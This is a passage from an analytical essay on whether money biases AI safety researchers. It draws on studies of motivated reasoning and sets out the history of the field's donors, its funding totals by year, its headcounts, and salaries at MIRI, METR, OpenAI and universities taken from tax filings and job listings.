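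Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that he and his colleagues were surprised at how easily they had found the effect. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's, and the participants still did not recognise a bias of their own. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, summed up his profession's attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". An AI researcher who says that her funding has not affected her estimate is probably sincere, but she would probably say the same if it had.

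The result is an average, and the researchers claimed an effect only among "some" experts. Others may have scored the files just as they would have for the opposing side, and nobody could identify those experts from a single set of scores.

Unlike the forensic experts, the debaters studied in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) had no clients, only a side to argue. They were taking part in international competitions where the organisers randomly assign teams to speak for or against a motion. According to the paper's 2019 version, the debaters learned their side shortly before the debate began. The researchers then asked them about facts relevant to the motion and rewarded accurate answers.

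Before anyone had spoken, the debaters had already shifted their factual beliefs toward whatever helped their side and become more confident in its position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument from both sides and when the reward for accuracy was increased tenfold. The earlier version also reported that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side, though the summary of the published article mentions only the factual beliefs and the confidence.

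These were experienced debaters who had argued both sides of many questions and knew that their side had been assigned at random. If preparing a speech can change their beliefs about facts, a researcher who spends years writing articles and briefing politicians about the danger of AI may also persuade herself. This would happen to an unpaid campaigner too, but pay gives people the time to campaign.

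Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a related laboratory study that involved money directly. Participants took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done, so overrating themselves could cost them money. Those who knew they would have a chance to earn money by persuading others became more confident, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. The head of a safety charity who has to convince donors every year is in a similar position, and so is the founder of an AI company who has to convince investors that the product is safe.

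### From an afternoon to twenty years

The three experiments are short. No one has run a randomized experiment comparing people paid to worry about AI for twenty years with people who weren't.

Some of the findings probably do apply to long careers. A stake can affect people's judgement even when they aren't paid more for a particular answer, as with the forensic experts and the debaters. It can affect trained people who want to be accurate and believe that they are. It also appears to matter most when there are few rules to guide a judgement, and there are few for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

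An effect size of d = 0.85 on a psychopathy checklist can't be converted into percentage points of AI risk. The experimenters also assigned people to sides at random, while the early believers chose theirs because they already thought it was right. Kunda's evidence suggests that existing beliefs limit how far a person can move, so somebody with a settled view may shift less than a student who has never thought about the case. Prosecutors obviously want a high score, but it is less obvious that safety donors want a high estimate of AI risk.

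Time could either correct a bias or make it worse. A forensic expert submits a score once, but a researcher may have to defend an estimate for years against colleagues, hostile critics and events. The debaters, however, kept their bias even after an hour of opposing arguments, and researchers can avoid such arguments more easily by choosing whom they read and spend time with. A small bias also has many more chances to affect someone's judgment over twenty years than over an afternoon.

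In a hypothetical case with assumed numbers, a woman began worrying in 2005, when she worked in software and wrote about AI in the evenings. She put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. In 2026 she earns her living at a safety organisation, and since taking the job she has come across ten important findings. Five were alarming and should each have doubled her odds, while the other five were reassuring and should each have halved them. If she weighs them evenly, they cancel out and her estimate is still 10%.

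Now suppose she looks a little harder for flaws in the reassuring findings and usually finds some, so she lets each reassuring finding cut her odds by a third instead of a half. The five alarming findings multiply her odds by 32 and the five reassuring ones divide them by about 7.6, so her odds rise about fourfold and she ends at a probability of 32%.

| Findings since she took the job | Estimate if she weighs them evenly | Estimate if she discounts the reassuring ones |
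|---|---|---|
| Five alarming, five reassuring | 10% | 32% |
| Three alarming, five reassuring | 2.7% | 10% |

The bias in the bottom row is harder to detect. The evidence should have brought her estimate down to 2.7%, but her uneven weighing has kept it at about 10%. She can truthfully point to a 2005 post with the same figure, and a listener may take her constancy as proof that money has not affected her. The five alarming and five reassuring findings that took her to 32% would take a colleague at an AI company to 2.6%, if the colleague also started at 10% and discounted the alarming findings as she discounted the reassuring ones.

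She reached the initial 10% without pay, so the charge of paid-for belief doesn't apply to that figure. But her early date doesn't explain why the figure rose to 32% in the top row or why it didn't fall in the bottom row. The old figure is still useful because a critic who accepts it has only the change left to explain, and a real advance in AI might explain all of it. Most early believers recorded no figure, so nobody can make this comparison for them.

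A record of how she reacted to particular findings at the time would be better evidence. If she demanded larger samples from reassuring studies than from alarming ones of the same quality, that would support the critics. She could also ask herself what she would have thought of each study if it had come out the other way, the question that worked on people with opinions about capital punishment.

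A defender can reply that some early believers have publicly changed their views since the money arrived. Yudkowsky's turn to pessimism in the early 2020s was awkward for donors who had paid for technical work, but it raised his estimate of the danger, so it can't show that he would have been equally ready to lower it. Bostrom moved somewhat the other way in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, where he worried that alarm about AI might go too far and keep people from ever developing it. But he had always wanted superintelligence eventually, so this was more a change of emphasis than of belief.

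In October 2022 Katja Grace published a long list of objections to the standard argument for AI catastrophe. She had co-founded AI Impacts, a research project that began in 2014 and depended heavily on donors worried about AI. She did not conclude that the danger was negligible, but she had looked for weaknesses in her own side's case and published them where her funders could read them. That should be harder for someone whose pay is biasing her judgement.

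These cases count against the idea that money has made the early believers unable to reconsider. They are little help in estimating how often it has stopped someone, because people don't announce that they have failed to change their minds. People who decided that the danger was small may also have moved to other work without anyone noticing. A fairer test would take everyone known to have held the belief in 2010 and compare the current views of those who later made a living from it with the views of those who didn't. This would be feasible because there are only a few dozen names, but the most convinced were probably also the most likely to take the jobs.

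## The growth of funding after 2014 and the people who came with it

Nearly everyone who now earns a living from AI safety started after 2014, and nearly all the money came after that too. But the best-documented early donors believed in the danger before they funded work on it, and that belief clearly led to the first large donations. It is much harder to tell how many people came to believe in the danger because of the funding that followed.

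### From persuasion to payment

Jaan Tallinn's case is the simplest. He began to give only after he had looked for someone who could refute the Singularity Institute's arguments and failed to find anyone. The institute's staff told Karnofsky about this search to show that impressive people took them seriously, so they had a reason to make the search sound thorough. But the order of events is hard to doubt. Tallinn already had his money from Skype, and nobody was offering him a salary to be concerned about AI.

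His giving has grown a great deal since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has financed since 2019, has arranged about $216 million in gifts and grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the fund's 2025 funding went to AI. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, and the fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main round that year, a little over half of it from Tallinn.

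Holden Karnofsky took longer to persuade and left a better record. GiveWell first commented on the institute in *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), after several requests from readers. The post's writer knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president. Eight months later Karnofsky told the institute's staff he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted they were the right people to deal with it. He thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, but he kept his doubts after the two discussed the subject in 2011.

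In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. One objection was that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool like Google Maps works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, while an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to be a tool by default, and thought this would be far safer than an agent. He also thought the institute showed several signs of being ineffective, and that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

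He took the danger seriously. He imagined that the institute had designed a superintelligence it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if anyone switched it on. He later directed the field's largest budget, but at the time he refused to fund its best-known organisation, even though he shared many of that organisation's fears.

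Karnofsky and his colleagues then looked for rebuttals, much as Tallinn had. They approached senior computer scientists, attended a conference on the subject and read an online debate among critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In August 2015 GiveWell reported that it found the arguments against preparing for the risk largely unconvincing. Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had first assumed the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to state them, but that he gave up this assumption as he got to know the experts.

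The search had ties to the early believers. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, was by then a research analyst at GiveWell, and the 2015 overview recommended his collection of objections and replies, though he had not written it for GiveWell. A critic could reasonably suspect that this connection made the objections look weaker than they were, but it doesn't explain why the computer scientists failed to supply better ones.

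In 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. But his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. The field's largest donor therefore started with an estimate of the risk that few critics would call inflated.

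Large grants followed, including $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates that grant to 2016. Karnofsky was directing other people's money and could have spent it on fighting malaria or helping farm animals instead, so his job gave him little financial reason to choose AI. He may have been drawn to it by a wish to work on something momentous, as Yudkowsky may have been.

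Elon Musk acted fastest. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, to pass on to researchers. The gift was almost six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. By 2016 he was putting his effort and significant funding into OpenAI.

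Musk's gift is also an early example of money attracting researchers. The institute invited proposals on privacy, labour-market forecasting, legal liability for autonomous systems and proving that software meets its specification. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that many strong academics had applied. An economist could have won one of these grants without thinking that AI might kill anyone, so the money funded research whether or not it changed anyone's beliefs.

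The largest donors in 2026 are mostly people who have been in the field for a long time. In July the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier version of Manifund's list, noted with surprise that this was true of the big funders apart from the foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI. AI's recent prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. If fashion or profit had mainly driven the donations, many new donors should have appeared after 2022.

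### How much money arrived

No single series covers the whole period, and each published estimate counts something different.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending on explicit work to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same, with rough estimates for researchers at companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
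| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, but a loose forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists on AI safety |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants by Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $111 million to $216 million | Grants by about nine funders; the higher figure uses Open Philanthropy's own total |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Grants by the eight funders with figures on Manifund's list |
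| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected giving by 13 funders on the same list |

The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which counts money when an organisation spends it, so most of Musk's gift appears in 2016 and later. Part of the increase in those years reflects higher pay for people already in the field. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI, and the article notes that such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold.

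The range for 2024 comes from two different figures for one donor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes $63.6 million of a $111.2 million total to Open Philanthropy. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments that year at $168 million, including work on security and on training newcomers. Substituting this figure raises the total to about $216 million.

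The totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the rows in Manifund's table, and both are somewhat too high because some funders pass money to others on the list. They also include promised money, such as the more than $70 million that Coefficient Giving recently decided to give Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, to spend over two years. The 2026 figure includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of recipients by November, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its website.

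The grant totals for 2023 onwards leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on these teams. It multiplies the number of researchers by their average pay, then doubles the result to cover other costs. The author thought the estimate was probably too low because companies spend heavily on computing.

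These differences could easily change one year's figure by a factor of two, but they can't explain a rise of several hundredfold between 2014 and 2025. If the 2026 estimate is roughly right, donors will give more that year than the $1.6 billion Weiss-Blatt counted for the whole movement in her 2024 review.

### How many people the chronology reply covers

Two institutes did almost all the AI safety work in 2014. By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, most of them tiny. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

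By 2022 the field employed roughly 400 people full time, about 300 on technical research and 100 on policy, advocacy and similar work. By September 2025 it employed about 1,100, of whom 600 were technical staff. Both totals are rough estimates, made by listing organisations and guessing how many of their staff work on AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the 2025 count listed 10 people at his centre, which had about 18. Someone at a Cambridge institute said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff should have been counted.

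The count also excludes academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Their number has probably grown quickly. Major machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 (0.3% of all accepted papers) and 370 in 2024 (4.2%).

Nobody has asked all these people when they first believed in AI catastrophe, so any estimate of the early believers' share depends on assumptions. Suppose there were 50 identifiable early believers and 40 of them still work in the field. The figure of 50 fits the few dozen people who wrote about the danger, worked on it or volunteered before 2015. Those 40 would make up about 4% of the 1,100 workers. We should also add people who were persuaded by the blogs or books before 2015 and found a job in the field later. The table shows the result if they make up 5% or 20% of the remaining 1,060 workers.

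| Share of the other 1,060 workers persuaded before 2015 | Early believers now in the field | Share of all 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4% |
| 5% | 93 | 8% |
| 20% | 252 | 23% |

The bottom row probably overstates the share who believed before 2015. Anyone under 28 in September 2025 was at most 17 at the end of 2014. If a third of the workers are that young and none of them believed so early, the bottom row requires 30% of the older ones to have been persuaded before 2015, when the field consisted of two small institutes and their readers. The assumption about the younger workers could be wrong, as Yudkowsky, for example, was writing about superintelligence at seventeen. On any of these assumptions, the chronology reply doesn't apply to at least three quarters of the people now working on AI safety, and it may well not apply to nine tenths.

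A defender could object that headcount is the wrong measure. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro supplied most of the original arguments, and Tallinn has supplied a good deal of the money, so the reply covers a large share of the people whose judgement mattered most. This is a good answer to a critic who says the idea arose because of the money, but it doesn't help a listener who is impressed that a thousand specialists are worried and wants to know whether their salaries influence their concern.

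The end of 2014 is also a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. A student who became convinced of the risk in 2016 could see that Musk and Moskovitz were interested, but there were still very few jobs. That year Karnofsky complained that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to engage with the risk. The reply still has some force for such a student, but much less for someone convinced in 2023, when there were hundreds of jobs and several large donors.

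### Why newcomers believe

A programmer who joined a safety organisation in 2024 may have found no mistake in Omohundro's argument about machines and resources, and watched AI systems become capable enough for it to matter. She may have trusted people who had studied the question for longer. Or she may have taken a free course, won a grant, found a job and become more convinced as she settled into it. All three could be true, and she might not know how much each contributed to her belief.

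If the arguments persuaded a later recruit, it matters little when she or the founders came to believe them, because she can defend them herself. If she trusted the founders instead, the chronology reply covers her indirectly, because her belief came from theirs and theirs did not come from pay. But money may explain why she trusted them rather than Hanson, who had heard the same arguments and expected no sudden takeover. A donor who finances courses and reading groups influences which experts a beginner meets. And when a thousand people defer to the same ten experts, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the ten supplied.

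Some money now goes directly to recruiting. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million, almost all of it in 2026, according to Manifund. It offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to consider paying higher salaries to compete for talent.

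These grants show that donors are trying to increase the number of researchers. They are weaker evidence that funding makes people believe in the danger, because most people who apply for a grant to change careers probably took the danger seriously already. The money mainly gives them a job working on something that already worried them, though they then have a financial reason to stay worried.

A few years after awarding career grants, a grant-maker could test how much the money affects belief by asking applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. The two groups should have been very similar when they applied, so a lasting difference would suggest that the grant had affected their beliefs. BlueDot has probably made enough grants to try this, but no funder seems to have published such a comparison.

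The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was nearly a natural test of whether the belief depended on money. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations. If the belief depended on money, some believers should have left. The field instead grew from about 400 people to about 1,100 over the next three years. But other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which gave people a new reason to think about AI. The growth is therefore only slight evidence that believers don't need any particular donor.

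Donors don't simply give more money to more alarming work. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Coefficient Giving continued to support Epoch AI after three former Epoch staff founded Mechanize and argued publicly against Yudkowsky's case for doom. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. However, Epoch mainly collects data on AI's progress and does not campaign against the idea of catastrophe. An organisation trying to show that the danger is negligible would probably have more trouble getting funded by these donors, partly because Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

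### Belief as a route to AI wealth

Some early believers became rich, or richer, by helping to build AI. Shane Legg and his co-founders at DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010, and Thiel became one of their first large investors. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Musk helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. That same year, Dario Amodei was advising GiveWell on AI risk and suggested that the military uses of advanced AI might be among its most serious and least studied dangers. He later worked at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

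The chronology reply usually leaves out believers who started or financed an AI company around 2010. Its second premise, that early believers had no good reason to expect much money, is false of them. But their wealth came from building AI, so it gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. If governments acted on a very high estimate of the danger by stopping the largest projects, Amodei and Legg would lose a great deal. They benefit financially if people believe that careful companies can manage the danger.

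Wealth from AI companies may soon pay for much more of the safety field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion for all causes. Five percent of that would be $1.85 billion, about as much as all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Much of this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings and on the shares keeping their value.

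Some donors have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A researcher whose grant came from Anthropic's shareholders would be in a more awkward position, with one reason to think the danger large enough to justify her grant and another to think it small enough for the company to keep growing.

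## What safety and capabilities researchers are paid

The opportunity-cost reply assumes that safety researchers could earn more, in salary and equity combined, by making AI more capable. This is usually true for people at non-profits, but nearly all of the difference comes from equity. At least one safety non-profit now offers salaries as high as OpenAI's. The assumption is much weaker for safety researchers at AI companies, because they receive equity too.

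The 2024 figures below are what people actually received, because American charities have to report what they pay their officers and best-paid staff. These figures come from MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which covers METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous the newest AI models are. Most of the other figures come from job listings, in which California has required most employers to state a salary range since 2023. The range leaves out shares and bonuses, so the equity column contains few numbers.

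| Employer and job | Year | Seniority | Salary | Equity | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Yudkowsky | 2024 | Head researcher, co-founder | $599,970 | None | Tax filing |
| MIRI, Soares | 2024 | President | $236,614 | None | Tax filing |
| MIRI, nine other listed staff | 2024 | Mixed | $159,868 to $296,735 | None | Tax filing |
| METR, eleven listed staff | 2024 | Founder, managers, researchers | $144,693 to $268,462 | None | Tax filing |
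| METR, technical staff | 2026 | Experienced | $285,548 to $503,116 | None | Job listing |
| University of California, postdoctoral researcher | 2024 | New PhD | From about $67,000 | None | Official pay scale |
| UK AI Security Institute, research staff | 2025 | Junior to most senior | £65,000 to £145,000 | None | Job listings |
| OpenAI, safety researcher | 2026 | Experienced | $295,000 to $445,000 | Yes, amount not stated | Job listing |
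| OpenAI, head of preparedness | 2025 | Head of a safety team | $555,000 | Yes, amount not stated | Job listing |
| OpenAI, researcher on any team | 2026 | Middle grades | Not separated | About $1 million including salary | Outside estimate |
| Leading AI companies, most sought-after researchers | 2026 | Top | Not separated | Over $30 million including salary | Outside estimate |

### MIRI's filings and the forum figures

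In the forum argument about Mechanize, a commenter wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. MIRI's filing for 2024 lists $599,970 and $236,614, so both figures are right to within 1%. The only uncertainty is over Soares's benefits, listed as $10,635 in one part of the filing and $30,635 in another.

Yudkowsky's figure is recent, however. ProPublica lists each person's pay by year from 2014, and for most of that time he earned far less than this, and often less than his colleagues.

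| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Best-paid other employee listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $122,490 | $70,000 | $76,394 |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $221,795 |
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $399,839 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $599,902 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $277,830 |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $239,954 |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $296,735 |

The employee who earned $599,902 in 2021 was Edward Kmett, a programmer well known for his work on the language Haskell. MIRI was evidently willing to pay the kind of salary a company would pay for technical skill two years before it paid one to Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate. In 2022 three employees still earned more than Yudkowsky, whose pay then tripled in a year.

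The salary increase came while donations to MIRI were falling, although a critic might expect it to have followed a surge of donations from frightened people. MIRI received $25.8 million in 2021, then a total of only $3.4 million over the next three years, while it spent $18.7 million. It paid for the larger salaries mainly with money saved from 2021. Those savings also came from donors, so the filings show only that the raise didn't depend on new money.

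According to MIRI, its board looked at industry salary data before it set the pay of officers and directors, and anyone with a conflict of interest stayed out of the discussion and the vote. Charities commonly do this. When AI companies raise salaries, a non-profit that compares its pay with theirs has a reason to raise its own.

The salary column can understate what someone gets. The filing lists $222,834 in deferred pay and benefits for the researcher Scott Garrabrant on top of his $296,735 salary, for a total of $519,569. The column would also omit any gifts from donors directly to employees. Yudkowsky has said that he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, outside MIRI, that was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He didn't say how much it was worth.

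### How fast METR's pay has grown

Several METR employees were also paid by a related organisation in 2024. ProPublica lists that pay in a separate column of METR's filing, so the two columns must be added to find what each person earned. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation, for a total of $248,374. The best-paid person on the list, a member of the technical staff, earned $268,462.

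In March 2026 METR (2026) advertised for technical staff at $285,548 to $503,116, and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. The bottom of that range is above what it paid any listed employee in 2024. An older METR listing offered engineers and scientists $158,000 to $276,000, and another offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000.

In a general application form first posted in January 2023, METR called its pay competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, "excluding equity". On its *Careers* page, METR now compares its base salaries with those of the top AI labs. It also offers to match retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary, though US contribution limits probably keep the match below $25,000 a year for most staff.

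METR's pay is not typical. Hundreds of people work at safety organisations with smaller budgets, and someone on a first grant may earn a quarter of what METR offers. But other well-funded organisations may well follow METR on pay, with Coefficient Giving's encouragement.

Government and university jobs still pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay so that it can hire specialists. Even so, it offered its most senior researchers £145,000 (roughly $190,000) in 2025. A new postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, which includes Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, started at about $67,000 under the October 2024 pay scale.

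### From OpenAI's first filing to Meta's offers

OpenAI was a non-profit in its first years, so it also had to report its pay. In 2016 it paid more than $1.9 million to Ilya Sutskever, its research director, and more than $800,000 to Ian Goodfellow, who joined only in March. Both figures included signing bonuses. MIRI paid Yudkowsky about a fifteenth as much as Sutskever that year. A charity could evidently pay very well for skills that Google wanted.

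Even these sums were less than other employers offered. Sutskever told the New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times as much, and Wojciech Zaremba, another founding researcher, told Wired that he had refused offers of two or three times his market value. OpenAI also couldn't give them equity. It created a profit-making company in 2019 partly to offer staff something like start-up shares.

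Competition for researchers intensified in the summer of 2025, when Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money was not all a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Meta had recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, by offering him about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much.

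Pay for AI researchers varies widely, though defenders of safety researchers sometimes cite these numbers as if any competent machine-learning researcher could have been paid that much. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for most researchers at the leading companies, and more than $30 million for the stars. These are rough estimates. The company figure is based on what OpenAI researchers in two middle grades reported to the website Levels.fyi, and the figure for stars comes from news reports.

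Epoch attributes the spread to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small difference in ability leads to a large difference in pay. The effect occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people can't replace one who is slightly better. Actors meet both conditions better than truck drivers do. In American data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, while the same ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

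AI research meets the first condition because a few models serve nearly a billion users. If one researcher's ideas would add 1% to a company's revenue of $10 billion and another's would add 1.2%, the second is worth an extra $20 million a year to the company, though her contribution is only a fifth larger.

The second condition holds because companies are short of computing power. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at once. A star learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to learn from the same two, so the company would rather pay a great deal for the star.

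Companies have other reasons to pay so much. Those that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay heavily for a slightly better chance of winning it. A senior researcher also knows the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run, and may manage a large team. Nobody has a good way to measure how much better star researchers are, so Epoch can't show how much of their pay each cause accounts for.

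If Epoch is right, a star's pay is a poor guide to what an ordinary safety researcher could earn. Someone nearly as good as Deitke would earn much less than he does, probably closer to the million dollars his less famous colleagues get. That is still much more than MIRI or METR would pay.

### Non-profit safety work against capabilities work at a company

The middle of METR's advertised pay range is about $394,000. Epoch estimates that an OpenAI researcher in the middle grades gets about $1 million a year, which is about $600,000 more. A typical MIRI researcher earned $220,000 in 2024, about $780,000 less than the OpenAI figure. A senior researcher at the British institute earns over $800,000 less than that figure.

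All three gaps are large, and hardly any of METR's gap comes from salary. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), a job advertisement from April 2026, offered $295,000 to $445,000 before equity and any bonus. METR's range starts about $9,500 lower and ends about $58,000 higher. If OpenAI's other researchers have similar salaries, more than half of their million dollars is equity and bonuses.

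A METR researcher who moves to OpenAI may get no raise in her monthly pay, but she gains a stake in the company. That stake could be worth several million dollars over four years, or very little if the market for AI shares collapses before she can sell. A risk-averse researcher would value it at less than its current price, but she would have to be very risk-averse to think the two jobs pay the same.

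It is unclear what a capabilities team would pay Yudkowsky, who has published on AI for more than twenty years but has no record of training large models. Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI, so he could plausibly return to industry. The pay gap for each person depends on the offers they could get, and averages for OpenAI researchers can overstate it for people whose main skills are philosophy, writing or policy.

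### Safety and capabilities work inside one company

Someone who leaves METR for a company can get shares without working on capabilities. For one of its safety jobs, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, OpenAI asks for at least two years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering, and offers the same $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. Pay depends more on whether the employer is a non-profit or a company than on whether the work is on safety or capabilities.

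Some evidence suggests that companies pay safety and capabilities researchers similarly. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic listing for a safety job, says that pay within the range depends partly on a person's place on the company's internal performance ladders. During Meta's recruiting drive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company assigns each recruit a level and doesn't bargain over it. If the same ladders apply to every research team, safety and capabilities researchers at the same level should earn about the same.

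OpenAI also pays well for senior safety work. In December 2025 it advertised a salary of $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would lead its preparations for severe risks from its models. The salary alone is within 10% of what MIRI paid Yudkowsky.

But a common salary range doesn't prove equal pay. OpenAI could pay two recruits $400,000 each and give one of them three times as many shares, and the job listings wouldn't show the difference. No AI company publishes equity grants by team. The sites where employees report their own pay seldom separate safety researchers from the rest, and they have too few reports from safety teams for a reliable average. The best evidence would be pairs of offers that one person received at the same time for safety and capabilities work at the same company, but nobody seems to have collected them.

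The highest-paid capabilities researchers probably do earn much more than the highest-paid safety researchers. The reported offers of $100 million or more came from a laboratory set up to build superintelligence, and Epoch's explanation suggests why safety researchers would get fewer of them. A better training method can earn money from every user of a model, while a better way of catching a model's deceptions is harder to sell, even though it may be just as important. That could change if customers or governments refused to use models without it.

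The great majority of researchers will never get such an offer, and for them the pay gap between safety and capabilities work at the same company is probably small. A safety researcher at OpenAI who could move to a capabilities team may be giving up no pay by staying in safety.

### Safety work against ordinary software and academic jobs

The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The lowest salary METR now advertises for technical staff is more than twice that. MIRI's 2024 filing lists eleven staff members with an ordinary salary, and all of them earned more than the median developer, including those who worked on communications and management. A postdoctoral researcher who moved from a university to METR could expect to earn at least four times as much.

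The gap in this comparison reversed fairly recently. In 2016 Soares earned $70,000 a year for running MIRI, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, earned $76,394, while the median developer earned about $102,000. Yudkowsky earned a little less than the median in 2010 but somewhat more by 2016. A software engineer who joined MIRI in 2016 would usually have taken a pay cut even from an ordinary job, but one who joins METR in 2026 may well get a raise.

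The national median is a low benchmark for people this experienced, though. METR advertised $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to manage its cloud computing, and asked for at least eight years of professional experience. Someone with that background at Google or Meta would already have a high salary and publicly traded shares, so moving to METR might still mean a pay cut, even if she had never worked on AI.

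The reversal is clearest for people with few well-paid alternatives. A philosopher who would otherwise compete for temporary lectureships, or a mathematician finishing a PhD, can earn more in AI safety than in almost any other job that uses the same skills, outside finance and the AI companies. Many people in the field are in a similar position, and OpenAI's pay is a poor measure of what they gave up.

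### What company shares are worth

Shares in a private company are harder to value than a salary. Employees usually receive them gradually over about four years, a process called vesting, and can sell them only when the company arranges a sale or lists on the stock market. Until then, the best guide to their value is the price investors paid in the latest funding round.

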